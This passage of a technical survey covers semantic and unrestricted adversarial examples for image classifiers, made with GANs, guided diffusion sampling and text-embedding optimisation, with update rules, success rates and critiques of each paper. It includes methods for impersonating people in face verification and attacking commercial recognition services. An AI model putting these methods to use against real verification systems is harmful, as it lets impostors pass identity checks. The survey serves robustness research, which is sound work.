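| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The table shows that networks adversarially trained against small perturbations still get many readable images wrong. It isn't a direct comparison of PGD and the GAN, because PGD had to keep its perturbations small but could aim for any wrong class, and its success rate includes the images on which it failed. The SVHN network wasn't very robust to PGD in the first place.

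Few of these images fool other networks. Song and colleagues tested the MNIST images that people had confirmed on classifiers that the attack had not used. A network of the same design without adversarial training got 95.1% of them right, and two versions of a ResNet, a common image network, got 92.7% and 93.7%. The certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. Adding the pixel pattern, with changes of up to 0.3, lowered the accuracy of the undefended ResNet to 73.8% and of Kolter and Wong's classifier to 63.0%. Much of the transfer therefore came from the pixel pattern rather than the shapes of the digits, and the latent search alone seems to find mistakes mostly specific to one network.

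### Why such codes exist

To explain why the search succeeds, Song and colleagues adapt an older argument about pixels. Take a classifier with two classes whose answer depends on whether a score is positive or negative, and suppose that the score is roughly linear in the latent code:

score ≈ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₘzₘ + b

The attacker moves every coordinate by ε, choosing each direction by the sign of the coordinate's weight aᵢ so that the contributions add up, and the score changes by ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|. For example, with 128 latent dimensions, a step of 0.1 in each and weights of size 1, the score shifts by 128 × 0.1 × 1 = 12.8, enough to turn a lead of 5 for the correct class into a deficit of 7.8. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 1.1. The code itself moves a distance of only 1.1, while a typical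 code has length 11.3.

The result in this example depends heavily on the size of the weights. With weights of 0.05, the shift would be 0.64 and the answer probably wouldn't change. An image also has more pixels than a latent code has coordinates, so a pixel attack would produce a larger shift if the weights were equal. The weights need not be equal, however, because changing one latent coordinate can alter much of the image.

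A bigger assumption is that the generator is ideal, meaning it produces a valid image of the requested class from every code. If so, any disagreement between the classifier and the requested label is the classifier's error. A real generator sometimes produces the wrong thing, and the attack is biased towards those cases because it searches for disagreement. Suppose that, of 1,000 random codes, 20 give a misdrawn digit that the classifier correctly classifies as something else, and 10 give a good digit that it misclassifies. The generator is wrong for only 2% of codes but causes two thirds of the disagreements.

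Song and colleagues have a separate argument for imperfect generators. They consider a random matrix with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is at most

4εK · √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm

This limit is lower for a network with fewer inputs and more outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so they conclude that a small step is more likely to disrupt the classifier than the generator. Ignoring the small term in δ, the limit is about 143εK for a generator with 128 latent numbers and 784 pixels, and about 1,610εK for a classifier with 784 pixels and 10 classes.

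The argument is suggestive at best. Both figures are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't prove a larger change. Trained networks don't have independent weights, and the researchers concede that they haven't proved the relation for non-linear functions. The average change per pixel also doesn't reliably show whether a digit keeps its class, since changing a few pixels can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. The evidence that most of the images were valid comes from the crowd workers.

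### Searching around a given picture

An attacker who starts from a real image needs its latent code. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* trains a generator G and then an inverter network I, so that G(I(x)) resembles the image x and I(G(z)) is close to the code z. The attack then searches outwards from I(x), using only the predicted label. It draws 5,000 random codes within 0.01 of I(x), then widens the range by another 0.01 and draws 5,000 more, until some change the prediction. Reaching a distance of 0.1 this way takes 50,000 queries. Starting with a wide range and narrowing it made the search about four times faster.

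On MNIST, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* used codes of 64 numbers to attack a random forest of five decision trees (90.45% accurate) and LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits (98.71%). Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet read it as a 3. The images that fooled the forest tended to look closer to the originals than those that fooled LeNet. The paper measures robustness by how far an attacker has to move from the original to fool a classifier, which requires no labelled data.

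That measure depends on the assumption that the edits don't change the true label. In a second experiment, the classifier told churches from towers in 64×64 photographs with only 71.3% accuracy. The edits that changed its prediction from "church" to "tower" sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or replaced a tree with a tower. In the other direction, one edit turned a woman in front of the Eiffel Tower into a building. These edits can help show what the classifier looks for, but they are doubtful as attacks because a narrow building with a sharp roof may be a tower.

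### Editing named attributes

An attacker who searches latent space at random can't choose what changes. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the change to named attributes. They mostly use Fader Networks, in which an encoder is trained to represent a face without encoding a chosen attribute, such as glasses, and a decoder reconstructs the face from that representation and a number for the attribute. Increasing the number for glasses adds glasses to the face. The attacker keeps the representation fixed and backpropagates the target classifier's loss to the attribute numbers alone, so the attack adjusts only a handful of values, and sometimes just one.

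Joshi and colleagues attacked a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy on CelebA, using 500 test faces. They compared the optimised attack with a simpler one that tries ten random attribute settings and keeps the worst one for the classifier. They also tried AttGAN, a network that edits many attributes at once. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack for a selection of their runs, so lower means a stronger attack.

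| Editing model and attributes | Optimised attack | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fader: glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader: age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader: nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader: glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Three Faders in a row: glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| AttGAN: five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN: the same and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

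Joshi and colleagues conclude that more attributes make a stronger attack, and they support this with a theorem for a simplified case. They consider a linear classifier and an attacker who can move an image in only k directions. Their bound on the error rate depends on k, whereas the comparable result for pixel attacks depends on the number of pixels. This agrees with the linear argument of Song and colleagues, in which the attacker's reach also grows with the number of adjustable values.

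The table only partly supports the conclusion. Three Faders in a row did slightly worse than the nose-shape Fader alone, even though the attacker could have left the glasses and age unchanged. With AttGAN, gradient descent on five attributes did clearly worse than ten random guesses, and on six attributes it did only one percentage point better. The number of attributes seems to matter less than how well the optimiser can steer the editing model.

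It is also unclear how many of the edited faces are valid. The main experiments had no human labelling, and both AttGAN runs could add a moustache, which people also treat as evidence of gender. The classifier still correctly classified some edited faces with severe artefacts, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that networks tolerate large semantic changes better than large pixel changes.

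### Mixing features between two versions of a face

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold. If the threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the network wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs that show different people. The attacker tries to impersonate someone by editing a photograph of another person until the network accepts the two as a match.

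The attack starts with StarGAN, another face-editing network, and changes a single attribute, such as hair colour from black to blonde. Moving between the original and edited versions gives the attacker one number to adjust. At the 1-in-1,000 threshold, this impersonated the other person in only 0.08% to 0.31% of cases, depending on the verification network.

Their own method mixes the two versions inside the network. StarGAN's encoder E turns an image x and a list of attributes into a grid of features, from which the decoder draws the picture. With c for the original attributes and c′ for the changed ones, the attacker forms

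mixed features = β · E(x, c) + (1 − β) · E(x, c′)

Here β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the grid. A weight of 1 keeps the original feature and a weight of 0 uses the edited one. The attacker adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to minimise the embedding distance plus a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring weights. The penalty keeps the picture from breaking up. Success rose to 100% at the 1-in-1,000 threshold and 99.45% at the stricter 1-in-10,000 threshold.

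These rates slightly overstate how well the method works, because Qiu and colleagues ran the attack with 17 attributes on each of 1,280 people and counted a person as a success if any of the 17 images worked. At the stricter threshold, single attributes such as a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and glasses succeeded more often.

The 0.08% and 100% results used the same attribute and differed only in the number of adjustable weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger space gives the attacker more freedom. It seems that the detailed pattern of weights causes the impersonation, while the blonde hair provides a plausible place to hide the change. The result is semantic in that a viewer can describe the visible edit, but it would be wrong to say that the verification network confuses people who dye their hair.

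The attack transferred better when its images were made to pass a stricter threshold. Images that only just passed the 1-in-1,000 threshold on one network passed it on three others 11% to 24% of the time. Images made to pass the 1-in-10,000 threshold passed the 1-in-1,000 threshold on the same three networks 84% to 89% of the time. A standard pixel attack, tested the same way, succeeded 53% to 62% of the time. On two commercial verification services, images made on a substitute network succeeded 68% and 37% of the time at the looser threshold. Editing the attribute first and then running the pixel attack succeeded 47% and 20% of the time, so mixing features improved transfer beyond what the edit contributed.

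The method also works on images other than faces. In one street scene, Qiu and colleagues added a car next to a pedestrian, and a network that labels every pixel no longer marked the pedestrian, who was still clearly visible.

### Styles and noise in StyleGAN

StyleGAN separates the coarse features of an image from the fine ones without anyone naming them in advance. A small network turns the latent code into "styles", numbers that set the scale and offset of the feature maps at each layer of the generator. Each layer also receives random noise, which determines incidental detail. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, styles in the early layers control the viewpoint, styles in the middle layers control the furniture, and styles in the last layers control colours and materials.

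Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attack by adjusting these inputs. With y for the styles and η for the noise, one step is

y ← y − ε · sign(∇ L) and η ← η − δ · sign(∇ L)

where L is the classifier's loss for the class that it initially found least likely, or for a wrong class of the attacker's choice. This is the sign step of PGD without the projection, and it moves styles and noise where PGD moves pixels. The step sizes on LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, were ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.2. The attacker can restrict the change to the first six, middle six or last six of the 18 layers and so choose roughly what kind of feature will change.

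The attack took very few steps. On 1,000 random images per setting, fooling an LSUN classifier took an average of 6.8 updates of the styles or 3.7 of the noise, and forcing a particular wrong class took 9.1 or 4.5, respectively. As in the attack of Song and colleagues, the updates continue until the classifier is wrong, so its accuracy on these images is necessarily 0.0%. In human checks, 98.7% of majority votes on the style-based images matched the intended label.

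Changing the style inputs altered colours and poses and sometimes added or removed objects, which fits the definition of a semantic change. The images made by changing the noise inputs were barely distinguishable from the originals, despite a large pixel distance, and no feature of the content that a viewer could name had changed. On faces, where the target was again a gender classifier, some style changes affected traits related to the label itself. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that some women's faces became more masculine and that some men lost their beards.

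Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a certified ImageNet classifier that uses randomised smoothing, classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise-based adversarial images and 21.7% on style-based ones, with 400 images of each adversarial kind. The certificate only guarantees a stable answer for changes below a given l2 norm, and these images exceed it, so the caveat about the certified MNIST classifiers also applies to their claim that the attack can "break" this defence.

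### Face recognition from the predicted label alone

All the gradient attacks above need access to the target or to a good substitute. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, assume the attacker sees only the predicted label. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, applies HopSkipJump, an existing pixel attack, in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN.

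The attacker needs a source photograph, whose appearance the result should have, and a target photograph, whose label it should get. An encoder network turns each into a latent code of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The attack starts at the target's code and moves towards the source's code until the label is about to change. It then tries small random steps in many directions and uses the resulting labels to estimate the direction of the boundary. Next it steps back into the region with the target label, moves towards the source again, and repeats the process. Formally, the attacker minimises the distance between the codes w_adv and w_source subject to f(G(w_adv)) = target label.

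The label never changes, so the success rate is 100% by construction, and the attack is judged by how closely the result resembles the source. Na and colleagues attacked a network that recognises 307 celebrities with 87.8% accuracy. They measured resemblance with a similarity score from another face-recognition network, where a higher score means a closer resemblance.

| Queries | Latent-HSJA | HopSkipJump on pixels |
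|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 |
| 1,000 | 0.719 | 0.569 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

The latent attack does better with few queries because it changes the whole face at once, while the pixel attack is still removing visible noise. After about 10,000 queries, the pixel attack overtakes it, and the latent attack barely improves further. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two.

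The comparison favours the latent attack in one respect. The score for Latent-HSJA measures the adversarial image against the GAN's reconstruction of the source photograph, not the photograph itself, so it leaves out whatever the encoder lost. The researchers also used only photographs whose predicted label did not change after encoding.

A worse difficulty is that the network may not be wrong to classify the picture as the target person. The attack begins with the target's face and gradually turns it into the source person's, so if it stops partway, the picture may show a blend of the two. Na and colleagues used no human judges, and they report that the result is sometimes unsatisfactory even when the two codes are close. With the company's permission, they also tried five pairs on a commercial service that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. The average similarity was 0.694 after about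 20,000 queries, clearly lower than for their own network.

Na and colleagues found that a recogniser that must always choose a known name can confidently identify faces of people who don't exist as celebrities. Among 80,000 random faces from a StyleGAN trained on a different collection of photographs, the recogniser assigned at least one to 305 of the 307 celebrities, and for 200 of them it was more than 90% confident about at least one face. Na and colleagues don't count these faces as adversarial examples, since a random face may happen to look like the celebrity, but an attacker who has no photograph of the target can use them as starting points.

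### What limits attacks with GANs

A GAN rarely reproduces a photograph exactly, which weakens the claim that the result is an edited version of a particular photograph. Qiu and colleagues add an optimisation step just to reduce StarGAN's reconstruction error. Na and colleagues found that fitting a latent code to one photograph by gradient descent reproduced it more closely but gave overfitted codes that were unsuitable for their attack, so they used a less exact encoder. Reconstruction error doesn't necessarily invalidate the attack itself. In most of Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the classifier still labelled most randomly edited faces correctly, which suggests that reconstruction alone rarely causes misclassification.

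The attacks described here are also limited to digits, faces, or a few categories of scenes and objects. A generator trained on faces can't edit a street. Finally, attributes are hard to separate. Joshi and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and they worked around it by chaining single-attribute Faders. Entanglement matters most when the unwanted change affects the label, for example when an edit meant only to alter someone's age also changes their apparent gender and the target is a gender classifier.

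Inversion error and narrow domains still drew criticism in 2026. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise Latent-HSJA because inversion discards fine texture and can change the content, and because the attack depends on a GAN for faces. They also say the latent space has far fewer dimensions than the image, which leaves few directions to search. They don't list entangled attributes, although the "semantic drift" they blame on inversion is a related problem. This is one team's argument for replacing one older attack, so it doesn't show how widely other researchers still meet these limits.

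Their remedy is to use the generator only for the difference. With x for the photograph, z₀ for its code and z for the altered code, the adversarial image is

x + G(z) − G(z₀)

If z equals z₀, the formula returns the photograph exactly, so most of the reconstruction error cancels. They use a single autoencoder trained on ImageNet instead of a GAN for faces, and also apply it to photographs of places and to faces. They say the formula doubles the attacker's available dimensions from k to 2k, though their theorem proves only that the number is at most 2k.

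After 5,000 queries, the images Khine and colleagues produced scored above 0.99 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. A viewer would struggle to identify any change in them. The correction removes the GAN's visible flaws, but at that level of similarity it also removes most of the attack's semantic change.

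## New adversarial images by guided diffusion sampling

The GAN attacks of Song and colleagues search for a latent code whose image fools the classifier. A diffusion model builds its image over many steps, so an attacker can instead use guidance to push the image slightly towards a wrong classification at each step. The attacker gives the diffusion model the class that people should see, and guides it with the target classifier's gradient for a different class.

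### Deriving the guided score

Let y be the class that people should see and w the wrong class that the target classifier f should output. A diffusion model with a label input supplies the score ∇ log p(xₜ | y), which leads from noise to an ordinary image of class y. The attacker wants only those images of class y that f will label w. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy image xₜ under both conditions is

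p(xₜ | y, w) = p(xₜ | y) · p(w | xₜ, y) / p(w | y)

where w stands for "f labels the finished image w". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to xₜ removes the denominator, which doesn't contain xₜ. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, multiply the second term by a scale s that sets the strength of the attack:

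guided score = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s · ∇ log p(w | xₜ, y)

The first term keeps the picture in class y, and the second moves it towards pictures that f gets wrong. Neither network needs retraining.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, derive the matching rule for a sampler that adds fresh noise. Such a sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σₜ². The attacker wants to weight each possible draw by the probability that f gives to w. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly linear near μ, with gradient g, the weighted distribution is again normal with the same variance, and its mean is μ + σₜ²g. In practice, Dai and colleagues first draw xₜ₋₁ as usual and then shift it:

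xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(w | xₜ₋₁)

If σₜ is 0.1, s is 1 and the gradient for a colour value is 2, the shift is 0.02, a fifth of the typical random noise in that step. For the deterministic DDIM sampler, the rule is Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guidance formula with w in place of the intended class.

### Gradients from a classifier that has never seen noise

The derivation needs the probability that f will assign label w to the finished image, but during sampling only a noisy image exists. Halfway through the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, that image is still mostly noise, so a classifier trained on clean photographs cannot be relied on to label it correctly. The classifier's gradient shows how to change its prediction for the noisy image, but later denoising may undo that change.

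Dai and colleagues feed f the noisy image anyway, and they found that their guidance had little effect early in sampling as a result. They suggest training a separate classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did. That would give better gradients, but the separate classifier's mistakes may differ from the target's.

Kollovieh and colleagues start from the exact quantity. The probability that f will answer w, given xₜ, is the average of p_f(w | x₀) over all the finished images x₀ that could still emerge from xₜ. Finishing many images at every step would take too long, so they replace the average with a single value:

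p(w | xₜ, y) ≈ p_f(w | x̂₀)

Here x̂₀ is the one-step estimate of the clean image, which is closer to what the classifier was trained on.

The approximation can still be bad early on. Suppose f would give w a probability of 0.9 for half of the possible finished images and 0.1 for the other half. The right value is then 0.5. But x̂₀ is roughly the average of those images, a blur that resembles none of them, and f may assign w almost any probability for it. As the noise falls, the possible images become more alike and the error shrinks.

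### ScoreAG: synthesis and transformation

ScoreAG, an attack by Kollovieh and colleagues, has two modes. One, synthesis, starts sampling from random noise and follows the guided score, with x̂₀ in the second term. They tested it on a WideResNet, a common image network, with CIFAR-10 and two harder sets of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

In transformation, the attacker also supplies a photograph x*, and a third term pulls the estimate towards it:

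guided score = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s_w · ∇ log p_f(w | x̂₀) − s_x · ∇ ½‖x* − x̂₀‖²

Sampling still begins from pure noise, so the photograph affects the result only through this term. The formula assumes that the photograph and the wrong label are independent given xₜ. If f still classifies the final image correctly, the attacker raises s_w and tries again. This reduced accuracy to 0% on all three datasets.

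The two scales work against each other. With s_w at 48 on CIFAR-10, raising s_x from 16 to 64 cut the median l2 distance from the original from 1.12 to 0.43, below the usual limit of 0.5, while the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 0.10% to 0.34%. This suggests that an undefended classifier is easy to fool even with images very close to the original.

In one larger image, the attack removed a small fish near a tiger shark. The classifier then labelled the image a hammerhead, though the shark was still plainly a tiger shark. The largest change to any colour value was 188 out of 255. This is a semantic adversarial example in the full sense because anyone can describe the change.

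### AdvDiff: guiding the steps and adjusting the noise

AdvDiff combines the shift that Dai and colleagues derived for each denoising step with a change to the starting noise. Once an image x₀ is finished, the attack alters the noise x_T from which it came and samples again:

x_T ← x_T + a · σ_T² · ∇ log p_f(w | x₀)

where a is another scale. The gradient describes how the pixels of the finished image should change, and AdvDiff adds it to the starting noise directly, without backpropagating through the sampling steps. This saves a great deal of computation but has a weak justification. Dai and colleagues derive the rule by treating log p_f as linear all the way from the finished image to the starting noise, which are about as far apart as two images can be. Their own tests suggest that this part matters less. Guidance during denoising already gave a high success rate, and repeated changes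 to the noise made the images worse.

The MNIST experiments used 500 denoising steps and up to 10 rounds, and the ImageNet experiments used a latent diffusion model with 200 steps and 5 rounds. An untargeted version lowers the probability of the right class y instead of raising that of the target class w. It fools other networks more often, but its images are lower in quality.

### AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv: protecting the object

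In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues run a small PGD attack after each denoising step. The attack changes the noisy image to raise the classifier's loss for the correct label, and stops once the classifier is wrong. The change must stay within an l2 distance proportional to the noise level at that step, so the limit shrinks as the image becomes clearer. The next denoising step then removes some of what looks unnatural. On ImageNet, with 400 denoising steps and up to 25 PGD steps after each, one image can need 10,000 classifier gradients.

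AdvDiffuser can start from noise alone or from a photograph. With a photograph, it protects the main object with a mask m, which has a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel:

xₜ₋₁ = m · (the photograph, noised to step t − 1) + (1 − m) · (the attacked image)

The attack keeps the photograph unchanged where the mask m is 1 and can alter it where m is 0. The mask comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to find the regions that contribute most to a class. Chen and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the target classifier, so the mask protects the regions that classifier relies on, even if they are mainly background, such as the grass around a cow.

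*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines this kind of mask with AdvDiff's two adjustments. It replaces Grad-CAM with ScoreCAM, which overlays the classifier's internal feature maps on the photograph one at a time and measures how each affects the score for the class. In the paper's tests on ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 92.6% to 97.6% and improved the FID from 56.8 to 44.9.

ScoreAdv can also attack face recognition, where the attacker wants a generated face to match a given person's photograph. Huang and Tang compare the photograph with the clean estimate x̂₀, because the recogniser was trained on clean images. They give the classifier f the noisy image, although the same reasoning applies there too.

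The face attack transferred unusually well. On LFW, a collection of face photographs, images made using one recogniser succeeded against two others 83.9% and 97.5% of the time, while the best of seven earlier attacks reached 26.3% and 24.0%. The clean estimate may partly explain this by giving gradients that other networks share. But the generated faces may also have looked like the target person, which would make the recognisers' answers correct. Huang and Tang report no human check that could distinguish these explanations. The attack of Na and colleagues on celebrity recognition has the same problem.

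### Optimising a text embedding

An attacker can also change the prompt instead of the sampling rule. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, generates images from text. Its text encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the denoising network takes as input at every step. The attack SD-NAE optimises the embedding of the word that names the class.

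*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) describes a closely related attack. For the prompt "A high-quality image of a hamster", the attacker starts with the ordinary embedding and adjusts the part for the class until the classifier misclassifies the generated image. The diffusion model's parameters stay fixed. Because the embedding carries meaning, changing it can alter the image's content in ways that changing individual pixels would not.

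*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) gives a concrete update rule for such a search. It adds one extra token after the class name and repeats

τ ← τ + r · α · sign(∇ L(z, τ))

where τ is the token's embedding, L the loss to be raised, α the step size and z the starting noise, which stays the same throughout. The random factor r, between 0 and 1, helps the search escape from poor local solutions, and every number in τ must stay between −2.5 and 2.5. Because the embedding influences every denoising step, the gradient has to pass back through all of them. This is the expensive computation that guidance avoids.

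This search was meant to find failures of the text-to-image model itself, where a prompt produces an image of the wrong thing. An attacker who optimises an embedding against a classifier can run into the same failures. If the altered embedding for "hamster" produces a guinea pig, a classifier that labels the image "guinea pig" is correct.

### Success rates and what they measure

The table gives results for the attacks that use guidance. A lower FID is better.

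| Attack | Starts from | Data and target classifier | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAG, transformation | Photograph | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 100% | – |
| AdvDiff | Noise | MNIST, LeNet | 94.2% | – |
| AdvDiff | Noise | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 16.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | Noise | CelebA, adversarially trained gender classifier | 99.1% | 8.4 |
| AdvDiffuser | Photograph | ImageNet, ordinary classifier | 100% | 20.9 |
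| ScoreAdv | Photograph | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 44.9 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the choice of images, settings and implementation changes the results by more than most of the differences these papers report between attacks. AdvDiffuser's ImageNet FID is 20.9 in its own paper, 26.8 in the tests of Dai and colleagues, who wrote their own version of the attack, and 45.4 in Huang and Tang's tests. AdvDiff's success rate on ResNet-50 is 99.8% in its own paper and 92.1% in Huang and Tang's. In Huang and Tang's own comparison, ScoreAdv's FID is only 0.5 better than AdvDiffuser's.

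Chen and colleagues tabulate "success rates" between 9.8% and 11.8% for three robust CIFAR-10 networks and 0.27% for an undefended network. These must be the networks' accuracies after the attack, so the success rate on the robust networks was about 88% to 90%, somewhat below the "near 100%" they claim.

Transfer results are hard to interpret. AdvDiff's targeted images, made against ResNet-50, fooled a larger ResNet 20.5% of the time and a vision transformer 17.8% of the time. The GAN attack of Song and colleagues, rebuilt with BigGAN, reached 30.8% and 30.1% in the same test. Its higher rates could mean that it finds errors more classifiers share, or that it more often produces images of the wrong class, which any competent classifier would "fail" to give the intended label.

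### How strong the guidance should be

Multiplying the classifier's gradient by s has the same effect as raising its probability to the power s. Ideally, the sampler would therefore draw each finished image x with a probability proportional to

p(x | y) · p_f(w | x)ˢ

Suppose a diffusion model generates 1,000 images for class y. Of these, 979 clearly show y, and f gives w a probability of only 0.001 for each. Another 16 also show y, but f mistakenly gives w a probability of 0.6. The last 5 accidentally show w instead, and f gives w a probability of 0.99. Different scales would produce the following mixtures.

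| Scale s | Shows y, f is right | Shows y, f is wrong | Really shows w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| 5 | 0% | 21% | 79% |

Without guidance, hardly any images fool the classifier f. At a scale of 1, most images are adversarial examples. At 5, f classifies every image as w, but most of the images do show w. This is because strong guidance favours images that f classifies as w with the most confidence, and these are often clear pictures of w. An attack success rate that counts only f's classifications would still rise from one row to the next.

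Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments with ordinary guidance fit this pattern, since their classifier assigned fairly high probabilities to the requested classes before people could recognise those classes in the images. An attacker has to keep the guidance strong enough to change the classifier's prediction but too weak to change the class that people see.

Kollovieh and colleagues measured the effect of the guidance scale s in ScoreAG's synthesis mode. At s = 0, the classifier was about as accurate on generated images as on real ones. At s = 0.125, accuracy dropped sharply while FID changed little. By s = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen below random guessing, and the images were visibly worse. Even at 0.125, people gave the intended label to only 70% of the successful adversarial images, compared with 94% of images made without guidance.

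Too much guidance can also damage the picture without turning it into another class. When Dai and colleagues raised either of AdvDiff's scales to 10, instead of the usual 0.5 to 1, the images had noisy textures or were noisy all over. Huang and Tang similarly found that guiding more of the denoising steps, or guiding them more strongly, fooled the classifier more often but made the images worse.

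Guidance scales from different papers can't be compared directly, because some rules multiply the gradient by the noise variance and others don't. A scale of 0.3 in ScoreAdv therefore isn't necessarily weaker than one of 48 in ScoreAG's transformation mode. Dai and colleagues also warn that AdvDiff's scales need adjusting for each diffusion model.

One remedy, recommended by Kollovieh and colleagues, is to guide weakly, generate many images and keep those that fool the classifier. This preserves image quality, but if one image in five succeeds, each success takes five times as much sampling. It also keeps any image that fools the classifier by showing the wrong class, and the images that people labelled correctly only 70% of the time had been selected this way. *VENOM* (2025), an attack driven by text prompts, instead adapts the guidance during sampling and adds momentum, which carries part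 of each push over to the next step.

### Are the images more natural than a GAN's?

All four papers on guided attacks criticise earlier GAN attacks or present diffusion as the better basis for natural images, but only two tested a GAN attack on the same data. Kollovieh and colleagues compared ScoreAG with pixel attacks, perceptual attacks and other diffusion attacks. Huang and Tang say that GANs often produce lower-quality images, but their quality table includes neither a GAN nor AdvDiff.

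| Comparison | Same data and classifier? | GAN attack | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser and AC-GAN on CelebA, FID | Yes | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| AdvDiff and BigGAN on ImageNet, FID | Yes | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| AdvDiff and AC-GAN on MNIST, judged to show the wrong digit | Same data | 42.5% | 10.2% |

On faces, Chen and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained gender classifier as Song and colleagues. The diffusion images have a clearly better FID than the GAN's, and in Chen and colleagues' sample pictures the GAN sometimes fails to produce a coherent face. The reported success rates, 99.1% for diffusion and 91.1% for the GAN, are much less informative. Song and colleagues reported the same 91.1% as the share of fooling images that people still assigned to the intended gender. Chen and colleagues mention no such human check in their main text. If their 99.1% counts only the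 classifier's mistakes, the two percentages measure different things, and the GAN would score 100% on that measure.

The ImageNet comparison by Dai and colleagues is the most useful because they also measured each generator without an attack. Under attack, BigGAN's FID rose from 19.3 to 25.4 and the diffusion model's from 12.3 to 16.2, an increase of almost a third for both. By this measure, the adversarial diffusion images are better mainly because the diffusion model already produced better images without an attack.

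Another measure favours diffusion more directly. Precision, the share of generated images that fall among real ones, dropped from 0.95 to 0.81 for BigGAN and only from 0.94 to 0.90 for the diffusion model. Dai and colleagues have an explanation for the difference. A GAN's generator has learned to draw from random codes, and a code altered by a classifier's gradient may be unlike any that it met in training. AdvDiff spreads its changes over many small steps, each followed by more denoising. (They also report a much smaller fall in the inception score, but that score depends on a classifier's confidence, and they acknowledge that adversarial images which fool this classifier distort it.)

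The MNIST comparison is the only one of the three in which people judged the label. Twenty participants looked at 50 digits from each attack and marked those that seemed to show a different digit from the intended one. They marked the digit in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. The GAN did far worse here than in the original experiments of Song and colleagues, where crowd workers rejected 11% to 15% of the digits. The two studies used different tasks and counted answers differently, and Dai and colleagues may also have run a weaker version of the GAN attack.

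An adversarial image can also be called "natural" because the attack changed very little. AdvDiff's images score 0.96 for structural similarity, apparently measured against the image the model would have generated without the attack. Dai and colleagues call the changes imperceptible and say they mostly follow the object's outline. AdvDiffuser's edited photographs score between 0.97 and 0.99. Few of these images would have a change of content that a viewer could name, so they are unrestricted adversarial examples but not clearly semantic ones.

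Both comparisons also used fairly old GANs. Poursaeed and colleagues had already used StyleGAN to make adversarial images in 2019, and people nearly always gave their style-based images the intended label. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tested an attack of that kind. Their results suggest that guided diffusion gives more natural adversarial images than AC-GAN and BigGAN, but do not show whether it also beats the best GAN attacks.

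## Editing a real image through a diffusion model

ScoreAG can take a photograph as input, but it starts from fresh noise and guides the result towards the photograph during sampling. Editing attacks instead start from noise they get by inverting the photograph. If the attacker changes nothing, denoising returns roughly the same photograph, so any large difference in the finished image comes from the attack.

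Most of these are transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with gradients from a substitute classifier.

### Invert, alter, denoise

The Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA) of Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues shows the basic procedure. It uses Stable Diffusion and works on the compressed grid z₀. DDIM inversion turns z₀ into a starting noise z_T over T steps. ACA adds a change δ to this noise, denoises over the same T steps and decodes the result. With f for the substitute classifier, L for its loss, y for the correct label and G for denoising and decoding together, the attacker wants to

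maximise over δ: L(f(G(z_T + δ)), y), with no number in δ larger than κ

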